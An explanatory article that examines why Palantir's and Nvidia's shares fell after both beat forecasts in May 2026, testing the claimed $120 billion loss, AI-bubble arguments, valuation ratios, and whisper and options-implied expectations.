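# Why Nvidia and Palantir shares fell after strong results in May 2026

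## What happened on 5 May and 21 May 2026

Palantir and Nvidia are American companies whose share prices rose many times over in the artificial intelligence (AI) boom that began at the end of 2022. In May 2026 each published quarterly results that beat analysts' forecasts, and each company's shares fell on the next trading day. Palantir's fell 6.9% on Tuesday 5 May, and Nvidia's fell 1.8% on Thursday 21 May. An article on The Motley Fool, an American investment website, put the combined fall at about $120 billion and called it a warning to Wall Street. The figure spread, some accounts described the two days' losses as a single sell-off, and commentators took the falls as a sign that AI shares were in a bubble.

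### The two companies

Palantir sells software that organisations use to combine scattered records, analyse them and run their operations from the result. Its customers are government agencies and large businesses, and its shares have traded publicly since 2020. American customers accounted for $1.28 billion of its $1.63 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir beats earnings expectations, raises full-year guidance as US revenue doubles* (2026).

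Nvidia designs accelerators, the chips that other companies use to train and run AI models, and also sells networking equipment, software and complete computer systems. Data centres brought in $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 April. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and internet companies that buy most AI chips. *Nvidia tells skeptical investors that AI is ready to go mainstream* (King, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $725 billion on AI this year.

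Both companies' revenue grew by 85% on the year before, from very different bases. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was fifty times Palantir's.

### The results and the forecasts

Before a company reports its results, analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of them. Data firms such as FactSet, Bloomberg and LSEG average these forecasts to get the consensus, and a reported figure above the consensus is called a beat. Companies also publish forecasts of their own revenue or profit, called guidance, which investors compare with the consensus too. Because a share is a claim on future profits, guidance can matter more to its price than the results of the quarter just ended.

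Palantir and Nvidia both beat consensus forecasts for total revenue and profit per share, and both gave guidance above consensus. In the table, Palantir's figures and the forecasts for them come from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Palantir raises its full-year 2026 revenue guidance on strong U.S. government demand* (2026). The forecasts for Nvidia are FactSet's, reported alongside the results in *Nvidia beats expectations again as AI boom drives revenue surge* (Katanich, 2026).

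| | Palantir, 4 May | Nvidia, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $1.633 billion | $81.6 billion |
| Consensus | $1.54 billion | $78.9 billion |
| Size of the beat | 6% | 3.4% |
| Adjusted profit per share | $0.33 | $1.87 |
| Consensus | $0.28 | $1.75 |
| GAAP profit per share | $0.34 | $2.39 |
| Revenue guidance, next quarter | $1.797 to $1.801 billion | $91.0 billion, plus or minus 2% |
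| Consensus | $1.68 billion | $87.3 billion |

Palantir also raised its 2026 revenue guidance to between $7.650 billion and $7.662 billion, about 5% above the $7.27 billion analysts expected. That would be 71% growth on 2025, ten percentage points more than the company had forecast a quarter earlier. Revenue from American businesses was $595 million, below the $605 million consensus compiled by the data service StreetAccount. Palantir's contract figures later drew more scrutiny than this shortfall.

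The consensus forecast for Nvidia varies slightly by source. Bloomberg's figures, which King uses, were $79.2 billion of revenue and $1.77 a share, which reduces the revenue beat from 3.4% to 3%. For the quarter ending in July, analysts forecast revenue of about $87 billion on average, but individual forecasts went as high as $96 billion. Nvidia's outlook of $91.0 billion, which assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, was comfortably above the average, but even the top of its range, $92.8 billion, was below the most optimistic forecasts. Taborda (2026) noted this shortfall on the day in *US Stocks Close Higher, Dow Hits New High*, adding that Nvidia's guidance had commonly reached the upper end of analysts' forecasts in earlier quarters.

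The table has two lines for profit per share, and at Nvidia they differ by more than fifty cents. GAAP profit follows the standard American accounting rules, the "generally accepted accounting principles". Adjusted profit leaves out items that management regards as unrepresentative of the business, and the analysts' forecasts in the table refer to this version. Adjusted profit is usually higher than GAAP profit, but Nvidia's was lower this quarter because of its shareholdings in other companies. Nvidia recorded gains of $15.9 billion on them, which count as profit under GAAP even where it has not sold the shares. Nvidia (2026) removes these gains, some much smaller items and the associated tax from its adjusted accounts, which reduces net income from $58.3 billion to $45.5 billion. Adjusted profit per share beat the consensus of $1.75 by 7%. Comparing the GAAP figure of $2.39 with that consensus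 would overstate the beat as 37%.

The two companies also define "adjusted" differently. Starting this quarter, Nvidia counts stock-based compensation as an expense in its adjusted results, which came to $1.9 billion. Palantir's adjusted operating income of $984 million excludes this expense. According to MarketBeat, Palantir's stock-based compensation was $202 million in the quarter, with another $28 million in related payroll tax.

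### Rebuilding the $120 billion

Both companies reported after the close of regular trading, so investors' first full session to respond was the next day. Prices had already slipped in thin late trading on the evening of each report. Palantir fell from $146.03 to $142.09, as BeInCrypto's *Palantir Shatters Records With 85% Q1 Revenue Surge, Raises FY26 Outlook* (2026) recorded, and Nvidia fell from $223.47 to $222.12. Well over half of each stock's total fall came the next day, after those evening prices. Palantir closed at $135.91 on 5 May, and Nvidia closed at $219.51 on 21 May.

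A company's market value, also called market capitalisation, is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. The change in market value over a day is therefore the change in price multiplied by the number of shares:

- Palantir: $10.12 × about 2.40 billion shares = $24.3 billion
- Nvidia: $3.96 × about 24.22 billion shares = $95.9 billion

Together that makes $120.2 billion, and the arithmetic behind the headline is sound. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the American securities regulator, lists 24,221 million shares for 26 April and a rounded 24.2 billion for 15 May. Including shares that employees may still receive as pay would add roughly $2 billion to the total.

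Nvidia accounted for about four fifths of the combined $120 billion loss, although its shares fell only 1.8%, compared with 6.9% for Palantir. Nvidia lost more in dollars because it is a much larger company, worth about $5.4 trillion on the eve of its fall, while Palantir was worth about $350 billion on the eve of its own. Nvidia has 24.2 billion shares, so a one-dollar change in its share price changes its market value by $24.2 billion, roughly Palantir's entire loss on 5 May. The dollar total therefore mostly reflects Nvidia's fall. The $120 billion was about 2% of the two companies' combined value of nearly $5.8 trillion.

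Arguments about these shares often use the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by the last twelve months' revenue. A company worth $100 billion with $5 billion of revenue has a ratio of 20. Nvidia had fifty times Palantir's revenue in the quarter but only about fifteen times its market value, so investors were paying roughly three times as much for each dollar of Palantir's revenue as for each dollar of Nvidia's.

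The price-to-earnings ratio is the share price divided by yearly profit per share, so it depends on whether GAAP or adjusted profit is used. If Nvidia had four quarters exactly like the latest one, its ratio at $219.51 a share would be 29 on adjusted profit and 23 on GAAP profit. The whole difference comes from assuming that Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies would bring similar gains every quarter.

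### Two days in a rising market

Palantir's and Nvidia's shares fell 16 days apart, and the American stock market rose on both days. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose 0.8% on 5 May to a record 7,259.22 points, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 5/5/2026* (2026). It rose 0.2% to 7,445.72 on 21 May, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 5/21/2026* (2026). The index gained 3.4% from the close before Palantir's fall to the close on the day of Nvidia's. The retellings that describe a single $120 billion sell-off are therefore wrong. That figure adds Palantir's fall on 5 May to Nvidia's on 21 May, and it leaves out how Palantir's shares moved after the first date and how Nvidia's moved before the second.

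Palantir's share price had more than doubled in each of the three preceding years, but by 4 May it was down 17.8% for 2026. The Business Journal (2026) attributes the decline to worries about increased competition, which had weighed on many software companies. Before Nvidia's report, its shares were up 20% for the year, ahead of the S&P 500 but behind most other large chipmakers. The May fall deepened a months-long decline for Palantir, while Nvidia's shares lost only a small part of their gain for the year.

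The market rose on both days, so the raw percentages slightly understate how badly the two shares did. Subtracting the index's change from each share's change on the same day gives a market-adjusted move of about −7.7 percentage points for Palantir (−6.9 − 0.8) and about −1.9 points for Nvidia (−1.77 − 0.17, using unrounded figures). If both shares had matched the index on those days, the two companies would together have been worth about $132 billion more, so the Motley Fool figure is somewhat low on this measure.

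This correction is rough because it assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the index. Shares like these tend to swing more widely, so the shortfall on a day when the index rises would be a little larger. Nvidia is also the most valuable member of the S&P 500, so its own price affects the index it is being compared with. Adjusting for these two points would not change the conclusion that Palantir had a clearly bad day and Nvidia a mildly poor one.

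The war between the United States and Iran was the main outside influence on both days, through its effect on oil. Brent crude, the international benchmark, had cost roughly $70 a barrel before the war and briefly passed $115 on Monday 4 May. On Tuesday 5 May it fell 4%, to $109.87, after American military leaders said that the ceasefire still held. On 21 May Brent dropped from $109 in the morning to below $103. Share prices responded closely to oil prices. *S&P 500 rises as investors focus on Mideast peace hopes* (Carew and Hathi, 2026) describes how the index traded lower that morning and recovered in the afternoon on hopes of a peace agreement.

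Oil also affects share prices through interest rates. Higher oil prices raise inflation, which pushes up government bond yields. Higher yields tend to raise the discount rate, which is the yearly return investors require and use to calculate what future cash is worth today. A higher discount rate most reduces the value of companies whose profits lie far ahead. Raising the rate from 8% to 9% cuts the present value of $100 due in ten years from $46 to $42, a loss of about 9%, but cuts the value of $100 due next year by less than 1%. Investors who pay a high price for fast growth are paying largely for distant profits, so a jump in bond yields would have been a plausible explanation for the falls in Palantir and Nvidia shares.

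Rising bond yields do not explain the falls on these two days, because yields fell slightly on both, which should have helped share prices. The yield on ten-year US government bonds slipped from 4.45% to 4.42% on 5 May, and yields eased again on 21 May. They were still well above their pre-war level of 3.97%, which may have held down shares like these over the spring as a whole. The cause of the two falls was particular to the companies, or to how investors saw them.

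Other technology shares showed little sign that investors were abandoning AI in general. On 5 May the Nasdaq composite, which is weighted heavily towards technology companies, rose 1% and set its own record. Investors also rewarded at least some good results that day. Pinterest rose 6.9% after beating forecasts for sales and profit, the same percentage that Palantir fell after beating its own forecasts for both.

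Share price movements were more mixed on 21 May. Amazon, a hyperscaler and major Nvidia customer, rose 1.3%, Apple 0.9% and the network-equipment maker Cisco 3.4%. IBM rose more than 12%, but on news of government money for quantum computing, which has little to do with Nvidia's business. Software companies did worse. Salesforce fell 2.1%, more than Nvidia, and Intuit fell almost 20% after it cut the revenue forecast for its tax software and announced it would cut 17% of its staff. Walmart fell the most of the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index, losing 7.2% after a weak profit forecast and a warning about fuel costs. Carew and Hathi attributed Nvidia's decline to investors taking profits after a strong year and to expectations of tougher competition from rival chipmakers. Reasons of this kind often appear in market reports within hours and are hard to check, but both concern Nvidia in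 particular, which fits with Amazon's rise that day.

### What a loss of market value is

The $120 billion fall in market value did not take that sum out of the two companies or the stock market, although headlines about sums "wiped out" suggest it did. When investors trade existing shares, the buyer pays the seller, not the company, so a company's cash does not change when its share price does. The companies also did not have $120 billion to pay out. At the end of April Nvidia held $50.3 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, about half of its one-day loss of market value, and Palantir had $8 billion in cash and US government securities against a loss of $24.3 billion.

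In every trade the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so no cash leaves the market as a whole either. When the price of the latest trade falls, market value applies the lower price to every share, including the great majority that nobody sold that day. House prices work in the same way. If one house in a street of a hundred identical ones sells for $10,000 less than its neighbour did a month ago, an estate agent may value every house $10,000 lower. On paper the street has lost a million dollars, though only one house was sold and the other ninety-nine owners have neither paid nor received anything.

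The loss is still real to shareholders. Someone with 100 Nvidia shares could have sold them for $22,347 at the close on 20 May and for $21,951 a day later, $396 less. The last price is a fair measure of what a small holder's shares would fetch, but it overstates what all holders together could get, because if a large part of them tried to sell at once, the price would drop long before they had finished. Nvidia's owners could therefore never have collected the $5.4 trillion at which the market valued the company, or the $95.9 billion that came off that value.

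A lower share price can also affect the company itself, though more slowly. The shares it gives employees are worth less, and it has to hand over more shares when it uses them to buy other companies. But a lower price also lets a company buy back more of its shares for the same money. Along with its results, Nvidia announced up to another $80 billion of share buybacks. The full amount would have bought about 358 million shares at the 20 May price, and about 6 million more at the 21 May price.

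## The view that the falls warned of an AI bubble

The Motley Fool called the $120 billion a warning because of the prices investors were already paying for AI shares. In a bubble, buyers push share prices far above what the companies' future profits can support, and the prices later collapse. On this view, when a share falls after excellent results, buyers have begun to run out of reasons to pay more for it.

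The article gave four reasons for this view. Expectations for both companies were so high that good results could not meet them. Every major technology since the internet had gone through a bubble in its early years. Price-to-sales ratios above 30 had marked earlier bubbles. The Shiller price-to-earnings ratio, which measures how expensive the whole American market is, had passed 42, a level it had previously reached only at the end of the 1990s.

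The argument predates the May falls. In *Nvidia, Palantir, and AMD Have a Nearly $13 Billion Warning*, a Motley Fool column from August 2025, Sean Williams wrote that premiums like theirs "aren't sustainable over the long run". At the end of that year, Williams added that AI was nowhere near maturity and that no comparable trend in over three decades "has avoided an early innings bubble-bursting event". Williams also wrote of Palantir's repeatedly raised sales forecasts that "no upward surprise would be sufficient to justify the aggressive premium". In May, Palantir raised its forecast again and its shares fell, which closely matched what people who already believed in a bubble would have expected.

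### Palantir against four defence contractors

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, reached a similar verdict on Palantir by comparing it with large defence contractors. Burry argued that an investor could buy a basket of Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris for the $350 billion that Palantir was worth when it reported. According to the summary of his argument in SentiSense's *Palantir Stock Drops After Earnings Despite Strong Q1 Results* (2026), the contractors offer earnings and assets that Palantir cannot match.

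The four contractors currently earn far more than Palantir. They sell more than $180 billion of goods and services a year and keep roughly a tenth, about $18 billion, as operating profit. Palantir's revenue over the twelve months to March was $5.2 billion. At its latest quarter's operating margin of 46%, after the cost of paying staff in shares, that would produce $2.4 billion of operating profit. But Palantir is growing faster than the contractors, at 85% a year, and its shareholders are paying mostly for future profits, which a comparison of current profits leaves out.

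The comparison also dates from long before May 2026. Fortune (2024) made it in December 2024, when Palantir was already worth more than RTX, the parent of the missile maker Raytheon. RTX was then worth $157 billion, Lockheed Martin $121.6 billion and Northrop Grumman $69 billion. Palantir was worth about $326 billion even after its fall on 5 May 2026, so an investor who sold the shares in 2024 because of this comparison would have missed a large gain.

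Burry's estimates of what a Palantir share is worth run from $21 to $146 depending on the scenario, and the estimate that made headlines was $46, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michael Burry Says Palantir Is Worth $46. The Stock Trades at $130* (2026). The highest estimate is almost exactly Palantir's closing price on 4 May. Burry also had money at stake because he was shorting the shares, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. He told followers that he was also "shorting the business model", as MarketBeat's *Palantir Drops After a Blowout Q1* (2026) reports. His doubts extended to the wider market, and on the day Palantir fell he noted in *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026* (Burry, 2026) that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, had reached a record price-to-sales ratio of 6.73.

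### The threshold of 30 times sales

Williams bases the limit of 30 on history, saying that companies leading a great innovation have not kept ratios above it for long. There is no theoretical reason to choose 30 over 20 or 40. The best-known supporting case is Cisco, whose equipment carried the early internet much as Nvidia's chips now run AI. Nvidia and Palantir had already exceeded 30 well before 2026, with mixed results.

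| Company and date | Market value | Last twelve months' revenue | Ratio | The shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | about $555 billion | $15 billion | 37 | Fell almost 90% by October 2002 |
| Palantir, January 2021 | about $70 billion | $1.1 billion | 64 | Fell about 85% by the end of 2022 |
| Nvidia, May 2023 | about $940 billion | $26 billion | 36 | Rose almost sixfold by May 2026 |
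| Palantir, December 2024 | over $157 billion | $2.6 billion | over 59 | Rose about 80% by 5 May 2026 |

The table covers only four famous cases, and a proper test would follow every company whose ratio ever passed 30, including the forgotten ones. But the table does show an ambiguity in the rule, because a ratio can fall when the price falls or when revenue rises. Cisco's ratio fell because its share price collapsed. Nvidia's fell from 36 to 21 while its shares rose almost sixfold, because its revenue grew almost tenfold. Williams may be right that high ratios are unsustainable, but they can come down without a fall in the share price.

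The ratios for May 2026 need revenue for the latest four quarters. Palantir's revenue in 2025 was $4.48 billion, a figure the Miami Herald (2026) gives. Adding the new quarter's $1.63 billion and removing the $0.88 billion of the same quarter a year earlier makes $5.23 billion. Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January, and the same steps (add $81.6 billion, remove $44.1 billion) give $253.4 billion. On the eve of the falls, then:

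- Palantir: $350 billion ÷ $5.23 billion = 67
- Nvidia: $5,412 billion ÷ $253.4 billion = 21

Palantir was at more than twice the threshold, but Nvidia was well below it and would have reached it only at a share price of about $314, rather than $223. Nvidia accounted for about four fifths of the $120 billion, so most of the supposed warning came from a company that was below the article's own threshold. Williams had acknowledged in late 2025 that Nvidia was back under 30, after exceeding it as recently as early November.

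The threshold also doesn't account for differences in profit margin, the share of revenue that a company keeps as profit. Dividing a price-to-sales ratio by the profit margin gives the price-to-earnings ratio. At 30 times sales, a supermarket that keeps 3 cents of each dollar would cost 1,000 times its yearly profit. Cisco kept about a sixth of its revenue in 2000, so the same ratio meant about 180 times profit. Nvidia kept 56% in its latest quarter on the adjusted measure, which makes 30 times sales equal to 54 times profit.

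Investors who prefer the sales ratio can reply that margins this high attract competitors. If Nvidia's margin halved, a price of 54 times profit would become 107 times profit, with no change in its share price or sales. Palantir looks expensive even relative to profit. MarketBeat listed its price-to-earnings ratio as 216 on the day of the fall, apparently using 2025 profit, and the ratio is still about 150 when the new quarter is included.

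### The Shiller ratio

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, popularised a ratio that divides the level of the S&P 500 by its companies' average yearly profit over the previous ten years, with both adjusted for inflation. At the index's close of 7,259 on 5 May, a ratio of 42 implies average profits of about $173 a year for each unit of the index. Averaging smooths out good and bad years, which matters most in recessions. In the spring of 2009, shares were close to their cheapest in years, but a collapse in profits pushed the S&P 500's ordinary price-to-earnings ratio above 100, which made them look extremely expensive.

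The Shiller ratio has been nearly useless for predicting share returns over the next twelve months. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, but prices doubled before they fell, as Greenwood, Shleifer and You recall in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018). The S&P 500 gained 31% in 1997.

The ratio has a better record over ten years. High ratios have on average preceded a decade of poor returns. The worst case, which is also the most relevant, began at the end of 1999, when the ratio peaked at about 44. Ten years later the index was about a quarter lower. There have been exceptions. In May 2016 the ratio was about 26, well above its average of 18 in the data that Greenwood and colleagues use for 1926 to 2014, and the index rose to about three and a half times its level over the next ten years. The evidence is also limited, because the ratio goes back only to 1881, which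 gives just fourteen separate ten-year periods.

Rapid profit growth also raises the ratio, because the ten-year average still includes earlier years of lower profits. Nvidia's GAAP profit of $58.3 billion in its latest quarter exceeded its combined profit for the eight years to January 2023. A ratio based on forecasts of next year's profits avoids this problem but depends on the forecasts being right. By that measure, American shares had become somewhat cheaper over the year to November 2026 but were still more expensive than their historical median, according to the Federal Reserve's latest stability report (summarised in Chinese in 樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*).

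### Can anyone spot a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts warnings of bubbles. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that nobody has shown the declines to be predictable. On this argument, historians of bubbles pick out the booms that ended badly and leave out the rest.

Greenwood and colleagues tested this by collecting every boom they could find, whether or not a crash followed. They searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To avoid counting recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 run-ups, and counted a crash if an industry's shares then fell 40% or more from any point within the next two years.

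Twenty-one of the 40 crashed. An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of a crash over two years, so a steep rise made one much more likely. The risk climbed further with the size of the run-up:

| Minimum rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Run-ups | Share that crashed | Average return relative to the market, next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
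| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

Fama was still mostly right about average returns. After a run-up of 100%, an investor who held on for two years did about as well as the market, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Average returns turned negative only after the steepest rises, and there were so few of those that the result could be chance. Anyone betting on a fall also risked being too early, because prices in the industries that did crash rose another 30% on average before the peak. Shares in computer hardware makers met the definition of a run-up in March 1999 and gained a further 113% before collapsing.

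The same list weakens the claim that every new technology has an early bubble. Software shares rose steeply in 1978 and again in 1992 without crashing in the next two years, and after the 1978 run-up they more than doubled again. Software shares did crash in 2000, but that was eight years after the second run-up, and a prediction that can take that long to come true is little help in interpreting one day's fall in May 2026.

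Some features did separate the run-ups that crashed from the rest. In those that crashed, share prices had become more volatile and had risen fastest near the end, younger companies had led the gains, and more companies had issued new shares. The Shiller ratio also averaged 25 in these run-ups and 19 in the others, which gives some support to the Motley Fool's use of it. Sales growth averaged 29% in the run-ups that crashed and 23% in those that did not, a difference small enough to be chance. Fast-growing sales therefore did not protect an industry, and growth of 85% at Palantir and Nvidia does not rule out a crash.

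These odds do not apply directly to two companies, because Greenwood and colleagues studied whole industries, and single shares swing more. Their cases are also clustered, with eight of the 21 crashes belonging to two booms, in the late 1920s and the late 1990s. They found similar results for 107 run-ups in other countries, 53 of which crashed, but many of those coincided with one another.

### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

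The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shares the concern of columnists and short sellers about AI share prices. It counts a market correction driven by AI among the three main risks to the financial system. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI investment and profits falter, optimism fades, and share prices fall. Circular financing would deepen the losses. In these deals, a supplier invests in a customer or helps it borrow, and the customer commits to buying from the supplier. If the customer gets into trouble, the supplier can lose both the investment and the sales. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals since 2023 and found that $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt had been exchanged for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

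Boris Vujčić, the vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), writes in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms". Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the review's warning of "extreme market concentration" in American technology companies. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November that investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). The bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

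Officials have also compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble, as Euronews reported in *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The resemblance is closest in infrastructure investment. The Federal Reserve found in its report that investment in data centres may soon outpace the telecoms investment of the 1990s, and that borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

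The resemblance is weakest in profits. Many internet companies had no profits in 1999, while the hyperscalers have paid for much of their building from their own cash flow. The IMF acknowledges that the companies at the core of AI have so far been profitable and that this has eased the pressure on their valuations, as 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026) reports in Chinese.

### A high price and a bad day

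High prices can be a serious danger, but a one-day fall is not necessarily evidence of it. The official warnings, the Shiller ratio and the study of run-ups all concern the level of prices or how they reached it. If the danger was real, it already existed on 4 May, before either company's shares fell. Palantir's fall slightly reduced the danger by the Motley Fool's measure, the price-to-sales ratio, which went from 67 to 62. If the shares had risen 6.9% instead, the ratio would have been 72 and the case for a bubble would have been stronger.

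Similar warnings had also appeared before the shares fell in May. *Nvidia and Palantir Have Served Up a Nearly $11 Billion Warning* (2025) came out in July of that year, Williams's $13 billion version followed in August, and *Nvidia and Palantir Are Sending a $12.8 Billion Ominous Warning* (2026) came out in February. A reader who had seen these learned little from the new one. Williams may still prove right about the bubble, and conceded in one of these columns that "historical precedent can't guarantee that directional moves will occur".

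A fall is evidence of a bubble only if it is more likely in a bubble than in a sound market. Soundly priced shares also fall after good results when buyers had hoped for better. If, for illustration, shares fall after 50% of good reports in a bubble and 40% in a sound market, someone who began with even odds on a bubble should move to 56% after one such fall and 61% after two, provided the falls are independent. Palantir's 6.9% fall is probably stronger evidence than this example assumes, while Nvidia's 1.8% fall is weaker, because its shares move that far on many ordinary days.

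Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest what stronger evidence of a bubble would look like. Rising volatility is the warning sign most like a single bad day, but they measured it as a change over a year, across an industry and relative to all other shares, so one fall of 1.8% barely affects it. By contrast, in 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

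## The view that the good news was already in the price

Shares can fall after good results without any bubble if investors had already paid for results that good. Traders call such news "priced in". The people who bought Nvidia before 20 May may have been counting on another strong quarter, in which case getting one gave them no new reason to pay more. Within hours of Nvidia's fall, *Stocks navigate choppy session as oil prices swing* (2026) attributed the weak response to investors having come to expect blowout results. This explanation fits Nvidia well but Palantir less well.

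### How news gets into a price early

A share price reflects the outcomes investors think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose a share would be worth $225 if the company beats the consensus forecast and $200 if it misses. Investors who are 97% sure of a beat would pay about $224.25 the day before (0.97 × $225 + 0.03 × $200). A beat then adds 75 cents to the price, or 0.3%, while a miss takes off $24.25, or 11%.

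The 97% figure comes from *What to Expect from NVIDIA's Earnings* (Discacciati, 2026), which on 19 May reported those odds of an Nvidia earnings beat from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *Is Wall Street Nervous About Nvidia's Q1FY27 Earnings On May 20th?* (Bihani, 2026) gave odds of 90%, at which the beat in the example would add $2.50, or 1.1%. Because a beat was almost certain, its size and the company's guidance mattered more than whether it happened. Prices respond to the gap between the news and what investors actually expected, and the published consensus is only an estimate of that expectation.

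Share prices also move between reports as forecasts change. When Nvidia reported in February, analysts expected revenue of $72.8 billion for the quarter to April, according to Newsquawk's *EARNINGS PRIMER* (2026). Nvidia's own guidance of about $78 billion was 7% higher, and by May the consensus had risen to $78.8 billion. Nvidia then reported $81.6 billion. That was $8.8 billion more than analysts had expected before the guidance, but they had already raised their forecasts by $6 billion before the report came out.

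Over a longer period, an even smaller share of the improvement came on the day of the results. Otto (2026) traces the consensus forecast for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the same quarter, which rose from $53.8 billion in June 2025 to $72.8 billion in mid-May 2026. Nvidia reported $75.2 billion, so 89% of the increase from the June 2025 forecast to the reported figure was already in the consensus before the results.

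Ray Ball and Philip Brown found a similar proportion in *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers* (1968), one of the founding studies of how share prices respond to accounts. They studied the annual profits of 261 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1957 to 1965, separating companies that had done better than expected given general business conditions from those that had done worse. Over the year before the announcement, shares in the first group rose and shares in the second fell. Investors had already learned about 85% to 90% of the information in the annual profit figure from faster sources by the time a company announced it. The similarity to Nvidia's 89% is partly coincidence, because Ball and Brown measured share prices, not forecasts. They also studied annual profits, whereas a modern quarterly report comes with guidance, which can be entirely new information.

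### Nvidia's habit of beating forecasts

Nvidia gives cautious revenue guidance, and analysts tend to stay close to it. For the quarter to April, the company guided to between $76.4 billion and $79.6 billion. The consensus fell inside that range, and revenue was $2 billion above the top of it. According to Newsquawk, the bank RBC expected before the report that both the results and the new guidance would be 3% to 5% above consensus, as in the previous three quarters. An investor who knows this pattern will add a few per cent to the consensus before deciding what the shares are worth.

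According to the research firm Zacks, Nvidia's revenue beat the consensus forecast by about 4.1% in November 2025 and 3.6% in May 2026. If investors had come to expect a 4% beat, that meant about $81.9 billion in May. The $81.6 billion that Nvidia reported would then have been 0.4% less than they expected, even though it was almost $3 billion above the consensus.

The February report weakens this example. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $68.1 billion, only 2.9% above the consensus from the forecast service Visible Alpha, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). Visible Alpha's average forecast for the May report was $78.5 billion, and Nvidia beat it by 4%. Investors who expected another 2.9% beat after February were looking for about $80.8 billion, and actual revenue was 1% higher than that.

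The May surprise was therefore slightly negative or slightly positive, depending on the earlier quarter used for comparison and the data firm. The May beat was 3% on Bloomberg's consensus and 4% on Visible Alpha's, a gap wider than the 0.4% shortfall in the example. Investors who are used to a company beating forecasts can find a beat disappointing, but these figures are too imprecise to show that this happened in May.

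### Whisper forecasts

Investors also exchange informal estimates of what the market really expects, known as whisper forecasts or whisper numbers. The consensus covers only published forecasts. The funds that own most of the shares make forecasts too but usually keep them private, so the public learns about their expectations through brokers' notes, news reports and rumour.

Some people calculate a whisper from the company's record of beating forecasts. In an interview in Venema's *Nvidia Earnings* (2026), Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management did this for an earlier Nvidia report. He started from a forecast of $1.51 a share, noted that Nvidia had last beaten the forecast by 6.6%, and arrived at a whisper of about $1.60. Adding the same 6.6% to May's consensus of $1.75 gives $1.87, which is what Nvidia reported.

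Mejia (2026), in *Palantir (PLTR) Q1 2026 earnings results beat EPS and revenue expectations*, gave another whisper for May, this one for Palantir's profit per share. Bihani took one for Nvidia's revenue from BitMEX Research, and Newsquawk reported what the Swiss bank UBS thought investors hoped to see in Nvidia's guidance.

| | Consensus | Whisper | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, adjusted profit per share | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.33 |
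| Nvidia, revenue | $78.9 billion | $80 billion or more | $81.6 billion |
| Nvidia, revenue guidance | $87.3 billion | $90 to $91 billion | $91.0 billion |

Each figure at least matched the whisper, but it beat the consensus by much more. Nvidia's guidance was 4% above consensus but at most 1% above what UBS thought investors wanted. Palantir's profit was 18% above consensus and 3% above the whisper. If the whispers were right, these figures contained little news, and neither share price should have moved much. Nvidia's fall of 1.8% roughly fits that, but Palantir's fall of 6.9% does not.

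Palantir's record of beating forecasts raises the same puzzle. Barchart's *Palantir's Commercial Momentum Meets a Valuation That Still Assumes Near-Perfection* (2026) uses GAAP profit, which had exceeded forecasts by 41% to 63% in each of the three previous quarters. In May the company reported $0.34 a share against a forecast of $0.22, a beat of 55%. This was within the earlier range, so investors who expected another large beat got what they expected.

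However, whisper numbers are weak evidence. Nobody audits them, and Palantir's earnings per share beat theirs by only one cent, when companies round that figure to the cent. The UBS range is the most reliable of the three, because it was given before the report by a bank that talks to large investors. Vested Finance's *NVIDIA Q1 FY27 earnings* (2026), written after the report, put the whisper number for guidance slightly lower, at $89 billion to $90 billion, and attributed the fall in Nvidia's shares to how narrowly its guidance beat that number.

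### What options traders expected

Options prices before each report contain another forecast, backed by traders' money, of how far the shares will move. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell at one. Buying both with the fixed price set at the current share price is called a straddle, and it gains from a large move in either direction. Option Strategist's *NVDA Earnings* works through a case in which Nvidia's shares stood at $135 and a straddle cost $10. The shares had to move by more than $10, or 7.4%, for the buyer to profit. Traders call that percentage the implied move.

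| | Palantir | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Implied move, up or down | 8.35% | 6.5% |
| Actual move | −6.9% | −1.8% |
| Actual as a share of implied | 83% | 27% |
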